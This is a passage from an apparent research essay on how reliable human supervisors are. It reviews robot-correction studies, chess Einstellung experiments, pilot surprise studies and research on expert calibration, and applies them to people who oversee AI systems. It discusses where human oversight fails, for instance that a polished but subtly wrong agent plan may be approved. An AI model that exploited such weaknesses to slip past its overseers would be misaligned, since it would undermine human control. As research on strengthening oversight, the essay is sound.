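A driver who takes over can see the result of each steering movement and correct it. An attentive driver also takes over before the car reaches the strangest states, which is good for safety but leaves few records of how drivers would respond in those states.

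HG-DAgger also depends on experts taking over at the right time, and there is some evidence that the experts in this experiment chose sensible moments. Kelly and colleagues recorded the learner's "doubt" (the disagreement among its networks) at each takeover and used the later values to set a threshold. When they started the trained policy in states above that threshold, it collided about 12 times as often per metre as when they started it in states below. However, people learn to recognise danger on a road over years of driving, and someone supervising an unfamiliar machine may have no comparable experience.

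A person's decision not to correct a robot also matters, because some training methods count it as approval. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) identifies two common assumptions behind this: that people step in only when the robot is about to make a mistake, and that they judge accurately whether a correction is necessary. It notes that the robot's own behaviour might change how much error people tolerate.

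*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) draws on an experiment with 120 participants and 3,585 corrections. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following paths planned in advance, some of which led to the wrong target. The researchers studied what the timing of a correction reveals about the goal, but a similar design could measure how often people miss a real error or correct a harmless movement.

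### Letting the robot ask

Watching a robot continuously is tiring, and one person can't watch many robots well. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have the robot request help instead. Two measures trigger a request:

- Novelty is the disagreement among several policies, much like the "doubt" in HG-DAgger.
- Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task from its present state, with later success counting for a little less.

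The risk measure flags familiar but delicate moments, such as lowering a ring over a peg. The designers choose a rough limit on how often the robot asks for help, say on 1% of steps, and the program sets both thresholds from the robot's past states. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed actions are close to theirs and the estimated risk is low.

In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, a robot trained this way succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials. It succeeded in 57 when the person decided when to step in during training, and in 49 when the researchers removed either trigger.

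Ten people supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game, which they left whenever a robot needed help. The robots completed an average of 9.2 insertions per session, compared with 5.1 when participants had to watch all three and decide for themselves when to help, even though they had no card game to distract them then. Participants also found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 21 under the next-best system for requesting help.

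The method spares people most of the work of watching the robot, but when a request for help comes, their attention is elsewhere and the robot is already stuck or in a new situation. The participants coped, but it is easy to see where a ring has to go. Hoque and colleagues measured completed tasks and the demands on the supervisor, but did not check whether individual corrections were good. They warn that advice may be unreliable in states a supervisor would not normally reach, because it is hard to work out the right behaviour there without controlling the robot. Taking control helps when a person can safely try something and see what happens, but much less when the first attempt has to be right.

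The triggers also miss cases in which the policies share an error and the risk estimate is wrongly low.

### Scoring people's corrections

A trained robot's success rate depends on the learning algorithm as well as the supervisor, so it measures the supervisor's reliability only indirectly. A few studies score people's answers directly.

In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) asked 34 people to correct a simulated car as it drove toward a large orange ball. The car followed 12 recorded routes that imitated a half-trained learner's wandering. Participants turned a steering wheel to show what the car should have done, but the wheel had no effect on the car, as in the original DAgger. A path-planning program determined the correct steering.

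People's mistakes followed personal patterns, such as turning too far or not far enough, and too early or too late. A neural network that learned each person's habits improved the labels by 63% on a route held back from training. Some of this gain might have come from smoothing out random jitter, but the network's summary of each person correlated with both over- or under-steering and early or late steering, at about 0.7 in absolute value for each.

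These habits are very different from the random 30% errors in the grid simulation. More labels from the same person would not remove them, but a crowd might do better, since early and late steerers could partly cancel each other out. Correcting for the habits is also possible, but it requires practice problems with known answers, and Schrum and colleagues assume that people keep the same habits from task to task. That assumption seems reasonable for another drive to an orange ball, but much more doubtful for a situation in which the person has no settled habits.

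*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring label quality state by state. Eight people with experience in remote robot control supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, and took over when they thought it was failing or making no progress. The researchers had separately trained a strong policy for each task, and used it to estimate how many steps from the goal the robot would be after each possible action. They scored an action by dividing that number by the number for the best available action, so 1 is perfect and 2 means the action leaves the robot twice as far from the goal as the best one would.

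Ordinary demonstrations scored 1.91 on average and corrections scored 3.16. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections. About 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from its goal.

These results may understate the supervisors' ability. Someone who moves the arm round to grasp an object from the other side scores worse on this measure even if the grasp would work. Teegavarapu and colleagues think that such differences in strategy largely explain why people's actions also scored below those of the finished policies. The participants also could not choose their starting position and had to take over a moving robot in the middle of a failed attempt. All this could make corrections worse than demonstrations even in familiar states, and the study did not record how far each state was from anything the person had practised.

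*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared supervisors with different levels of experience. At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems. Everyone saw the same recorded run of each tunnel and could step in once, by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from there and measured how much of the tunnel the robot explored.

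The 11 people with some robotics knowledge and the five experienced operators did significantly better than the robot did on its own, but the 11 novices did not. In one tunnel system, the robot's main mistake came late in the run, when it went back down a passage it had already explored. Few people noticed, and the robot covered more ground alone than with human help.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average, experienced operators at 6.8 and the middle group at only 4.2. A training scheme that kept only confident interventions would have kept the novices' interventions, which added little, and lost many of the useful ones from the middle group.

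Only 19 of the 27 people gave a rating, and five experienced operators is a very small group. The statistical tests also appear to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, which can make differences look more certain than they are. The study still suggests that people new to a robot can be confident without being useful. It can't show how experienced operators would perform in a tunnel unlike any they have seen, because none of the four tunnels was designed to be unfamiliar to them.

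A search for user studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that measures how the accuracy of people's labels varies with how far each state is from those they have practised. Such a study would have to record which states each supervisor had practised, then test the same person on states increasingly far from them, with a known right answer each time. Robot simulators make this quite feasible, but researchers in the field have mostly wanted to know which algorithm trains the better robot.

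### How laboratories collect and use corrections now

In earlier work, people labelled a robot's video after the fact, as the Berkeley students did. Recent projects usually combine human takeovers with a large amount of practice by the robot alone. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, describes a model that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles boxes. People step in to correct its mistakes, and it refines the details through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. This roughly halved the number of failures and more than doubled the rate of work on some of the harder tasks. People still have to judge the results, intervene and reset the scene between attempts.

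Practice makes a bad correction less harmful, because the robot can discover that something else works better. Teegavarapu and colleagues build on this by giving the robot a small reward for acting as the person did during a takeover. The reward matters less as takeovers become rare, until the robot learns almost entirely from whether it succeeds at the task. An existing model improved with this method put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of trials, while a method that combined imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning never did. But someone or something has to recognise success, which is easy with a bottle in a pocket and may be impossible in a low-feedback setting. A bad correction would then stay in the data with nothing to show that it was wrong.

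Other methods treat the correction itself as approximate. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) replaces the single action with a range of acceptable ones around the person's correction. The more the person and the robot disagreed, the wider the range. Suppose a robot was going straight ahead and the person steered it 20 degrees to the right. If the designers set the range to extend half the disagreement to each side, anything from 10 to 30 degrees to the right counts as acceptable.

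This works when a driver steers somewhat too far, but not when the driver steers the wrong way. Even at the greatest width these methods allow, the range in this example runs from straight ahead to 40 degrees right, so it never includes the correct steering angle if the car should have gone left.

Li and colleagues use the same idea to learn from stretches when nobody stepped in. Later versions of the policy label these stretches, and their labels get wider ranges than human corrections because the researchers trust them less. On a real tomato-picking robot, this raised success from 40% to 80% with the same human feedback. But the later versions learned from the human corrections, so a mistake in a correction can spread to states that no person labelled.

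Designers can also try to estimate whose answers to trust. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat each demonstrator's actions as a mixture of good and bad in unknown proportions. They train a program to guess which demonstrator produced each action. If one person acts well 90% of the time and another 10%, and both supply the same amount of data, nine out of ten good actions come from the first person. The program can use such differences to estimate each demonstrator's skill and the quality of each action together. On standard control benchmarks, it performed about as well as methods trained only on the good actions, even when every demonstrator acted well just 5–15% of the time.

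Like the models based on Dawid and Skene's, the method can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. It also needs people to differ in skill. Even when they do, the statistics only sort the actions into two groups, without showing which group is good. To find out, Pan and colleagues ask an expert at least one question, which the expert must answer correctly.

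## Experiments with experts facing altered or unexpected problems

Psychologists have come closer than robotics researchers to measuring how people's answers change in unfamiliar situations. They do this by giving experts altered versions of familiar problems. Most of the careful studies are of chess players and airline pilots.

### A good move that hides a better one

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water using three jugs. If the jugs held 21, 127 and 3 units and the target was 100, the solution was to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. Luchins gave people five problems of this type, followed by two that also had a much shorter solution. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, for example, the long method works, but so does filling the 23-unit jug and pouring off 3. More than 80% missed the shortcut. On a further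 problem that only the short method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of those who had not done the first five problems.

Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for attitude or mental set. A familiar solution comes to mind and keeps people from finding a better one. Luchins's participants had practised for only a few minutes, so his results are weak evidence about people with years of experience. In *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet looked for the effect in strong chess players. Chess suits this purpose because players are rated on a common scale, with an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200.

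Thirty-four chess experts, from candidate masters (about three standard deviations above average) to grandmasters (more than five), each studied a position with two ways to win. One was the "smothered mate", a famous trick in which a player gives up the queen so that one of the opponent's own pieces blocks the king's escape, which took five moves. The other was less familiar and took three. The players had to find the shortest win while thinking aloud, with no time limit.

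Players who missed the three-move win then saw a control position, identical except that one black bishop stood on a different square. This ruled out the smothered mate but still allowed the three-move win. The researchers also gave the control position to 24 weaker players to learn how hard the three-move win was to find without the smothered mate as a distraction.

All six grandmasters found the three-move win in the original position, as did three of the six international masters and two of the 11 masters. None of the 11 candidate masters found it. Everyone who missed it found it in the control position, so they had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it when the familiar win was also available.

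In a second experiment, new experts were asked simply for the best move in four harder positions and one easy one. The table compares experts who could see a familiar solution with much weaker players who could not. The second experiment's figures are averages over the four harder positions.

| Experts, familiar solution present | First experiment | Second experiment | Weaker players, familiar solution absent | First experiment | Second experiment |
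|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International masters (with grandmasters in the second experiment) | 50% | 92% | Class A | 63% | 91% |
| Masters | 18% | 69% | Class B | 13% | 66% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 35% | Class C (average players) | 0% | 47% |

In each row, the experts are about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, stronger than the players they match. At that gap, the weaker player can expect to score about three points in a hundred games. The estimate is rough because the groups in the first experiment were small (18% means two players out of 11, and 13% means one out of eight) and because two groups that both score zero could still differ in ability. The second experiment, which had more players and more positions, produced a similar estimate.

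The better players were less affected by the familiar move, partly because they often saw the best move first. When they did not, they were still more likely to find it afterwards. On three of the harder positions in the second experiment, international masters and grandmasters who missed the best move at first later found it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 32 for candidate masters. On the easy position, every expert found the best move, and the familiar move misled only weaker players. The effect therefore depends on how hard the better answer is for the player to find. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the way to avoid inflexibility is to gain more expertise.

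A third experiment is closer to the situation of a supervisor who knows a rule and meets an exception to it. Twelve chess players who specialised in one line of play solved a problem with a standard plan. They then solved a second problem in which the position of one piece made the plan a mistake. In the third problem that piece was still on the same square, but other small changes made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and all seven of the other players failed. Most of them considered the plan but rejected it because the piece was still where they had learned to see it as a warning sign.

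### Stopping early, and voting

The candidate masters who settled for the smothered mate searched for only about eight seconds after spotting it. On the control position, candidate masters took an average of two minutes to find the shorter win, so some of those who settled might have found it if they had kept looking. Bilalić and colleagues reject the idea that the successful players simply tried harder, because those players searched for no longer than the others. But a grandmaster may need only seven seconds for a search that takes a candidate master two minutes, so the times do not rule out that some players missed the shorter win partly because they stopped early.

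Early stopping would be the easier problem to fix in a supervisor, because a designer could require a minimum time on each answer or ask for a second solution before accepting the first. These measures would help less if the familiar answer also affects what people look at while they search.

The mistake was also systematic. Every player in the first experiment noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win, and most failed to find it. If 11 masters each have an 18% chance of finding the shorter win, independently of one another, a majority will find it less than 1% of the time. But about 89% of the time at least one master will find it and can show it to the others, who will see at once that it works. A group would therefore do far better here by discussing the problem than by voting. This depends on people being able to recognize the right answer once they see it, which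 a supervisor judging the long-term effects of a plan could seldom do.

Experts overestimated how well their colleagues would do. The researchers showed 12 other strong players both solutions to the smothered-mate position and asked how many of their colleagues would find the shorter one. They expected 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters to find it, but the actual figures were 18% and 0%. One said that no master would miss it. These players already knew the answer, which makes a problem look easier, so their forecasts do not show how confident they would have been in their own first solution. But the forecasts suggest that a designer who asks experts how reliable other experts will be in an awkward case may get far too high a figure.

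### Where the players were looking

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, used eye movements to explain how a familiar solution keeps strong chess players from finding a better one. Players who had found the familiar solution reported that they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. They unknowingly attended to information that fitted their first idea and neglected information that did not. The paper proposes that the same mechanism lies behind many other errors in reasoning, perception and memory. A chess experiment can't support so broad a claim, but the finding is important for oversight because it means that a supervisor's sincere report of having considered alternatives is weak evidence of a real search.

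The familiar move in most of those positions was good, but not the best. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, studied what happens when it is bad. They tracked the eye movements of 17 expert and 17 novice club players on four test positions, mixed with eight others to disguise the study's purpose. Each test position contained a move that looked like the start of a well-known checkmate, but the checkmate did not work. The move was still useful in one position, but in the other three it was a blunder that lost pieces or badly weakened the player's position.

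When the familiar move was useful, eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it. The other nine experts found the best move. All the players looked first at the familiar move, the experts within about 0.4 seconds. The experts who found the best move gradually looked away from that part of the board, while the players who chose the familiar move kept looking there until the end. When the familiar move was a blunder, no expert chose it in any of the three positions, and most novices avoided it too.

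This result, the most encouraging in the chess research, suggests that experts will abandon a habitual answer if they can see that it is bad, and that the errors they still make are often the less serious ones. However, in one position in the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, the familiar move led by force to a lost game, and a quarter of the international masters and grandmasters still failed to find the best move, as did 87% of the candidate masters.

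The most likely explanation is that the flaw was easier to see in some positions than in others, though nobody has tested this directly. An expert who has not noticed a disaster several moves away cannot be put off by it. A robot supervisor who recommends a bad grasp sees the object fall, while an overseer who approves a bad change to a large program may see nothing wrong for months.

### Changed rules and misapplied knowledge

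The chess experiments used awkward positions but kept the rules of the game. Some researchers have changed the rules, or set tasks in which an expert's knowledge suggests the wrong answer. These experiments can show whether experts lose only part of their lead or do worse than people who know less.

Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play a modified game against a computer. Some changes affected only the game's appearance, while others altered its structure, for example by changing which player starts the next round. The structural changes gave the experts more trouble than the novices, while the changes in appearance bothered the novices more. But Bilalić and colleagues point out that the experts still outperformed the novices in the modified game, though by a smaller margin than in the normal one.

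Psychologists usually summarise an experiment by Marchant and colleagues (1991) as showing that experienced tax accountants did worse than students at applying a new rule that overrode a principle the accountants relied on. This may be the closest match to what a supervisor faces when a system starts to act in a new way, because the accountants were working in their own profession and the usual principle was right almost everywhere else.

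Jennifer Wiley (1998) gave people word puzzles in which they had to find one word that goes with three others. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass". A baseball fan is likely to think of "home" first, because of home plate, and may struggle to drop the idea. On items designed to mislead in this way, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little. But Wiley chose the items to produce this result, and few real tasks would mislead one kind of expert so consistently.

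A well-known study of waitresses and bartenders is a reason for caution about such findings. Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt (1995) asked people to judge the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. The surface stays level however the container tips, but people who served drinks for a living judged it less accurately than others. Hecht and Proffitt suggested that this was because servers were used to thinking about liquid in relation to the glass. A better-controlled replication two years later found instead that people with more experience of handling liquids did better.

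Bilalić and colleagues object that most of this evidence comes from testing experts outside their expertise. They argue that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, in which a bridge expert is not an expert. Likewise, serving drinks doesn't train people to judge angles, and knowing about baseball doesn't train them to solve word puzzles. In their view, none of these studies shows that experts are inflexible in their own field.

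This argument about the nature of expertise is convincing, but it helps designers of correction schemes less than it might seem. They need to know how people perform when their experience no longer fits, whatever those people are called. The bridge players knew that they were playing by new rules, but an overseer with ten years' experience of one kind of software agent may be given a new kind that fails in different ways, and nobody will point out the difference.

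People can also be inconsistent when the rules haven't changed. In a study by Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner (2000), experienced bush firefighters made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread, depending on the context in which they saw the problem. One senior expert resolved the contradiction that had confused all the others. If experts' answers depend on context in this way, labels collected in one setting may not predict well how the same people would label the same state in another.

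### Surprise in the cockpit

Chess players and accountants know they have a problem to solve, but a pilot in an emergency must first realise that something is wrong, then work out what it is, and then remember what to do. Ordinary simulator training covers the last step much better than the first two, because pilots often know what is coming.

Surprise and startle are different reactions. Startle is a reflex triggered by something sudden or intense, such as a loud bang. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, report that it can impair a person's thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive. It can occur without startle, as when an automated system fails quietly and its behaviour slowly stops making sense. People who oversee AI systems from a desk are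 probably more exposed to surprise than to startle.

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on three emergencies that airline pilots rehearse regularly: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced each emergency once in the form used in training and again in a form they did not expect. They responded correctly and similarly to the training versions, but their responses to the unexpected versions were slower and less appropriate, and varied widely from pilot to pilot.

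The pilots were familiar with the emergencies but no longer knew in advance which procedure to use. Their responses also varied widely, whereas most people made the same mistake in the smothered-mate position. Averaging several pilots' answers might remove some of the error, but a crew in a stall has no time to collect them.

The researchers did not report checking how surprised the pilots were, which may be a weakness. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, designed an experiment to fill this gap. They put 20 airline pilots through the same stall twice, once when they expected it and once when they didn't. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to push the nose down to restore it. The pilots had just been briefed on the procedure and had practised recovering from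 eight unusual situations, repeating the last one until they got it right.

The researchers told the pilots roughly when the expected stall would happen. Before the unexpected stall, they pretended that a new part of the session had begun, about illusions of movement. Just as the stall started, they asked the pilot to look away from the main displays and rate any feelings of sickness. Half the pilots had the unexpected stall first.

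| Step in the recovery | Pilots who met the standard, stall expected | Pilots who met the standard, stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed down promptly and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot met more of the standards when surprised, and 14 of the 20 met fewer. The average time to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although some of that increase must be due to pilots looking away from the displays. One pilot said afterwards that he had been picturing a different task and needed to change his thinking first.

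All 20 pilots nevertheless recovered safely, though on average they lost about 12% more height when surprised. Surprise made them follow the procedure much less well but worsened the outcome only slightly, so whether their performance declined sharply depends on the measure. Landman and colleagues concede that their practice session did not make the pilots fully proficient. Several missed steps even when they knew the stall was coming, and better training might have made them more resistant to surprise. On the other hand, the pilots rated their anxiety at about the same level in both conditions, so the experiment probably did not reproduce the fear that a real stall would cause, and no simulator fully captures the danger and confusion of a real accident.

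### Practice that varies

If predictable training is part of the problem, less predictable training might help. Most of the same team tested this with 20 airline pilots in two groups of ten. Both groups practised dealing with an engine failure or a jammed rudder in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which was largely unfamiliar to them. Each group flew 14 short runs, about half an hour in all.

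The control group practised in the usual way. The instructors told them which fault was coming and how to respond, and the pilots repeated very similar runs in blocks. In the other group, the type of fault changed after every two runs, and its timing, its severity and the wind also varied. The instructors told these pilots only that something would go wrong, and explained each fault after the pilots had met it once. This group took longer to identify faults during practice, so at that stage it looked like the weaker one.

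All the pilots then flew a test that combined several faults. One engine lost more than half its power soon after the start of take-off, and the rudder later became much less effective. None of the pilots had practised landing with these faults. An aircraft with one strong engine and one weak one tends to turn and roll towards the weak side, and at low speed the controls cannot counter this. Pilots naturally add power when they are flying too slowly, but here that makes the roll worse. A pilot who understands this can reduce power on the good engine, or keep up speed during the landing.

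Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the control group. Of the other control pilots, four lost control in the air and four came down elsewhere. Three control pilots responded to the loss of roll control by adding power. At the critical speed near the end of the flight, the pilots with varied practice had the good engine at an average of 19% of full power, compared with 56% in the control group. The groups did not differ clearly in how fast they named the faults, so the advantage probably came more from understanding what to do than from quicker diagnosis.

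This is a very large effect for half an hour of practice, but the groups were small, and the test came soon after the training, so the benefit might fade. Every pilot also flew a separate test with an unrelated fault, a speed indicator that read increasingly low. The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they found this problem or how well they felt they understood it. With about nine usable results in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the simplest reading is that varied practice taught the pilots how uneven engine power affects an aircraft but did not make them better at handling surprises in general.

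Psychologists call the ability to apply knowledge to new kinds of problem "adaptive expertise", in contrast to routine expertise, which is the ability to do a known task quickly and well. A routine expert knows that pushing a certain lever fixes a certain fault, while an adaptive expert also knows why it does and can work out what else might help if the lever jams. The two may be impossible to tell apart on ordinary days, just as DAgger's guarantee can fail to reveal that a supervisor who drives well cannot recover from a skid.

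Interest in adaptive expertise has grown as machines have become more complicated. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that an advanced aircraft can reach too many states for lists of "if this happens, do that" instructions to cover. They also predict that unexpected events will become rarer and less alike as automation improves. Crews would then get less practice with such events, and that practice would help them less with the next one. This problem should be worse for overseers of AI systems, because aircraft at least follow the same physics from year to year.

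### Why some experts decline gently and others sharply

The size of the change does not explain well how much the experts' performance suffered. Moving one bishop barely changes how a chessboard looks, but it determined whether candidate masters could find the shorter win. The bridge players kept much of their advantage under new rules. A scheme that measures how unusual a camera image or a document looks could therefore predict poorly when the human supervisor will fail.

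It matters more whether the habitual answer visibly fails. Luchins's participants and the chess masters had an answer that worked, so they had no need to look for a better one. Experts did much better when the familiar move was an obvious blunder. A clumsy AI system may therefore be easier to oversee than a polished one. An obvious error in an agent's plan makes the overseer start to think, but if the plan follows the usual form and is wrong in one unusual respect, the overseer may recognise the form and approve it.

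Experts also keep more of their skill when they understand why their usual method works, and can therefore tell when it won't. The chess results and the pilot training both fit this account. Grandmasters have seen a vast number of positions and can distinguish ones that look alike to a candidate master. The pilots with varied practice had seen only a few situations, but those situations differed in ways that exposed the underlying principle. An overseer may have years of service without either kind of experience. For example, someone who has approved ten thousand nearly identical requests from an agent has had about as much variety as the pilots in the control group.

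Novices are not necessarily better overseers in unfamiliar situations. In chess, players weaker than candidate masters also tried the smothered-mate position, and all of them missed the shorter win. Novices did better than experts in cases where the experts' specific knowledge misled them, and nobody can count on that happening in a new situation. But an expert who is better than a novice may still not be good enough. The candidate masters were far better players than the average club member, and none of them found the shorter win either.

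Given these findings, a designer could reasonably have overseers practise on varied cases, some with planted faults, without telling them which fault to expect or whether there is one. The designer could also ask them to look for a second explanation before approving anything important, and occasionally test them on cases where the usual answer is wrong. The pilot experiment makes the first measure look promising. None of the studies tested the other two on people who supervise AI systems.

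### Problems that nobody can mark

Every result so far depends on someone knowing the right answer. The researchers had to know the shorter win themselves before they could use the control position in chess to show that the candidate masters knew it. If nobody had known about it, an observer would have recorded only that all 11 candidate masters agreed on the smothered mate.

The need for a known answer also leads researchers to prefer problems whose solution is clearly correct once someone points it out. This is probably why experts judged the smothered-mate position so easy after they had seen both wins. Questions without such a solution may be harder in a different way. Someone deciding whether an AI system's research plan is safe could miss the decisive fact, and might also be unsure what would count as one. It is hard to guess how an error rate measured in chess would carry over to such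 a decision.

The experiments may also be easier than real supervision. The instruction to find the shortest win hinted that a longer one was not enough, and people in a laboratory expect tricks. A supervisor who handles hundreds of routine cases a day gets no such hint. But the experiments may be harder in another way, because experimenters choose positions that are misleading, while many new situations at work are not. The studies can show that a certain kind of failure happens and what makes it worse, but not how often it happens in practice.

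These experiments also provide little evidence about learning over time. A chess player who sees the shorter win will probably remember it, and a pilot who lands badly in a simulator finds out within minutes. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein include such prompt, reliable feedback among their conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. Without it, a supervisor could make the same mistake every week and grow more confident each time.

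Chess partly avoids this difficulty because programs now play far better than any person. Researchers can use them to mark human answers in positions that no human player understands, and grandmasters have learned new ideas from such a program. A similar study of oversight would need a judge that is more reliable than the people it tests. Such a judge exists for proofs that a computer can check. But when someone must decide whether to let a capable system carry out an unfamiliar plan, a human supervisor usually does so because no more reliable judge is available.

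## Track records of experts who seldom learn whether they were right

When nobody can mark a supervisor's answers, a designer can still ask whether the supervisor has had any chance to learn the job. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), give two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition, meaning a judgement that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning:

- The environment must be regular enough that something the expert can observe reliably goes with what happens next, or with the results of possible actions. Kahneman and Klein call this high validity.
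- The expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn these cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

An experienced fire commander's feeling that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions, but a trader's feeling about a share does not, because the price already reflects any public information that could predict it, which leaves the trader nothing to learn from practice. People can still develop skill when luck affects the results. Poker players often lose good bets, but the game is regular enough for them to learn which bets are good.

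Sometimes the environment is regular, but the expert has never had the practice. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding. Hot steel behaves the same way there as anywhere else, but few commanders have had a chance to learn the signs. Many of the unfamiliar states that robots and software agents reach are probably like this. Someone with the right practice could judge them well, but the supervisor on duty may not have it.

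Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked". The standard example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so infected them and made the predictions come true. An overseer who blocks every plan that looks dangerous has a milder version of this problem. The lack of accidents seems to prove the overseer right, but there would be none even if the blocked plans were harmless.

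### How two opposed researchers came to agree

Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts who were good at their jobs. He found that fire commanders usually considered only one course of action, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they saw a problem. Other researchers in this tradition interviewed nurses who could tell that a premature baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. By questioning them carefully about particular cases, the researchers compiled a list of cues, including some that were not yet in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults.

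As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate as before. He named this the illusion of validity.

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert judgment but found that they had mostly been studying different jobs. A 1992 review by James Shanteau had already sorted professions in a similar way. Livestock judges, test pilots, astronomers and insurance analysts showed expertise. Stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. An auditor may be skilled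 at checking unpaid invoices but much less skilled at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven expertise is the rule, and that neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily identify its limits.

Kahneman and Klein's remaining disagreement was partly temperamental. Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident experts lose to a formula, and Klein enjoys hearing about formal procedures that fail. But they also had different experts in mind. Klein was thinking of engineers and weather forecasters, who tend to refuse questions outside their field, and he regards noticing that a case is abnormal as a mark of true expertise. Kahneman was more interested in people who apply real knowledge to a task it doesn't fit, such as a financial analyst who understands a company well and therefore feels able to say whether its shares are cheap.

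They agree that experts can be good at noticing that a situation is odd, but that nobody is good at telling whether their own intuition comes from skill. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, so a small amount of weak evidence that all points the same way can make people very confident. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

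A correction scheme might therefore work better if supervisors reported how typical a case looks rather than how sure they are. This would help with cases that look strange, but it would do little for the candidate masters in the chess experiments, because the misleading position looked to them like a textbook example.

### Forecasting rain and diagnosing pneumonia

Weather forecasters are the usual example of good calibration. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared several years of official rain forecasts for Chicago with the weather that followed. For most of the probabilities that forecasters gave, the actual frequency of rain was within a few percentage points of the forecast.

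Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead published a similar comparison for physicians in 1981. The physicians examined about 1,500 patients who had come to a clinic with a cough, and estimated each one's probability of having pneumonia. When they put the probability at nearly 90%, only about one in five patients had it.

The difference in feedback is an obvious explanation for the difference in calibration, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback because the tasks differ in other ways too. A forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and learns within a day or so whether it rained, while a physician may never hear what became of a patient with a cough. But pneumonia was also rare among these patients, so a physician who gave too little weight to its rarity would badly overestimate its probability. Rain in Chicago is fairly common, so forecasters were less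 exposed to this error.

Forecasting websites and prediction markets also give people regular feedback. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

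A good overall record can hide a bad one on unusual cases. Kahneman and Klein note that even weather forecasters are worse at predicting hail than at routine forecasts of temperature and rain. Suppose a supervisor gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence and is right on 794 of 980 routine cases but only 8 of 20 strange ones. The supervisor is right 80.2% of the time overall, which looks like nearly perfect calibration, but only 40% of the time on the strange cases, half as often as the stated confidence implies.

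### Clinicians against formulas

Experts may perform poorly because their judgment is flawed or because the world is unpredictable. One way to find out is to compare them with a simple formula that has no more information than they do. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that made this comparison, mostly with clinical psychologists predicting outcomes such as academic success or relapse. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the clinicians' information.

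William Grove and co-authors repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies, most of them from psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in eight, and the two did about equally well in 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Some of their largest advantages were in predicting university grades, suicide attempts and the length of psychiatric hospital stays.

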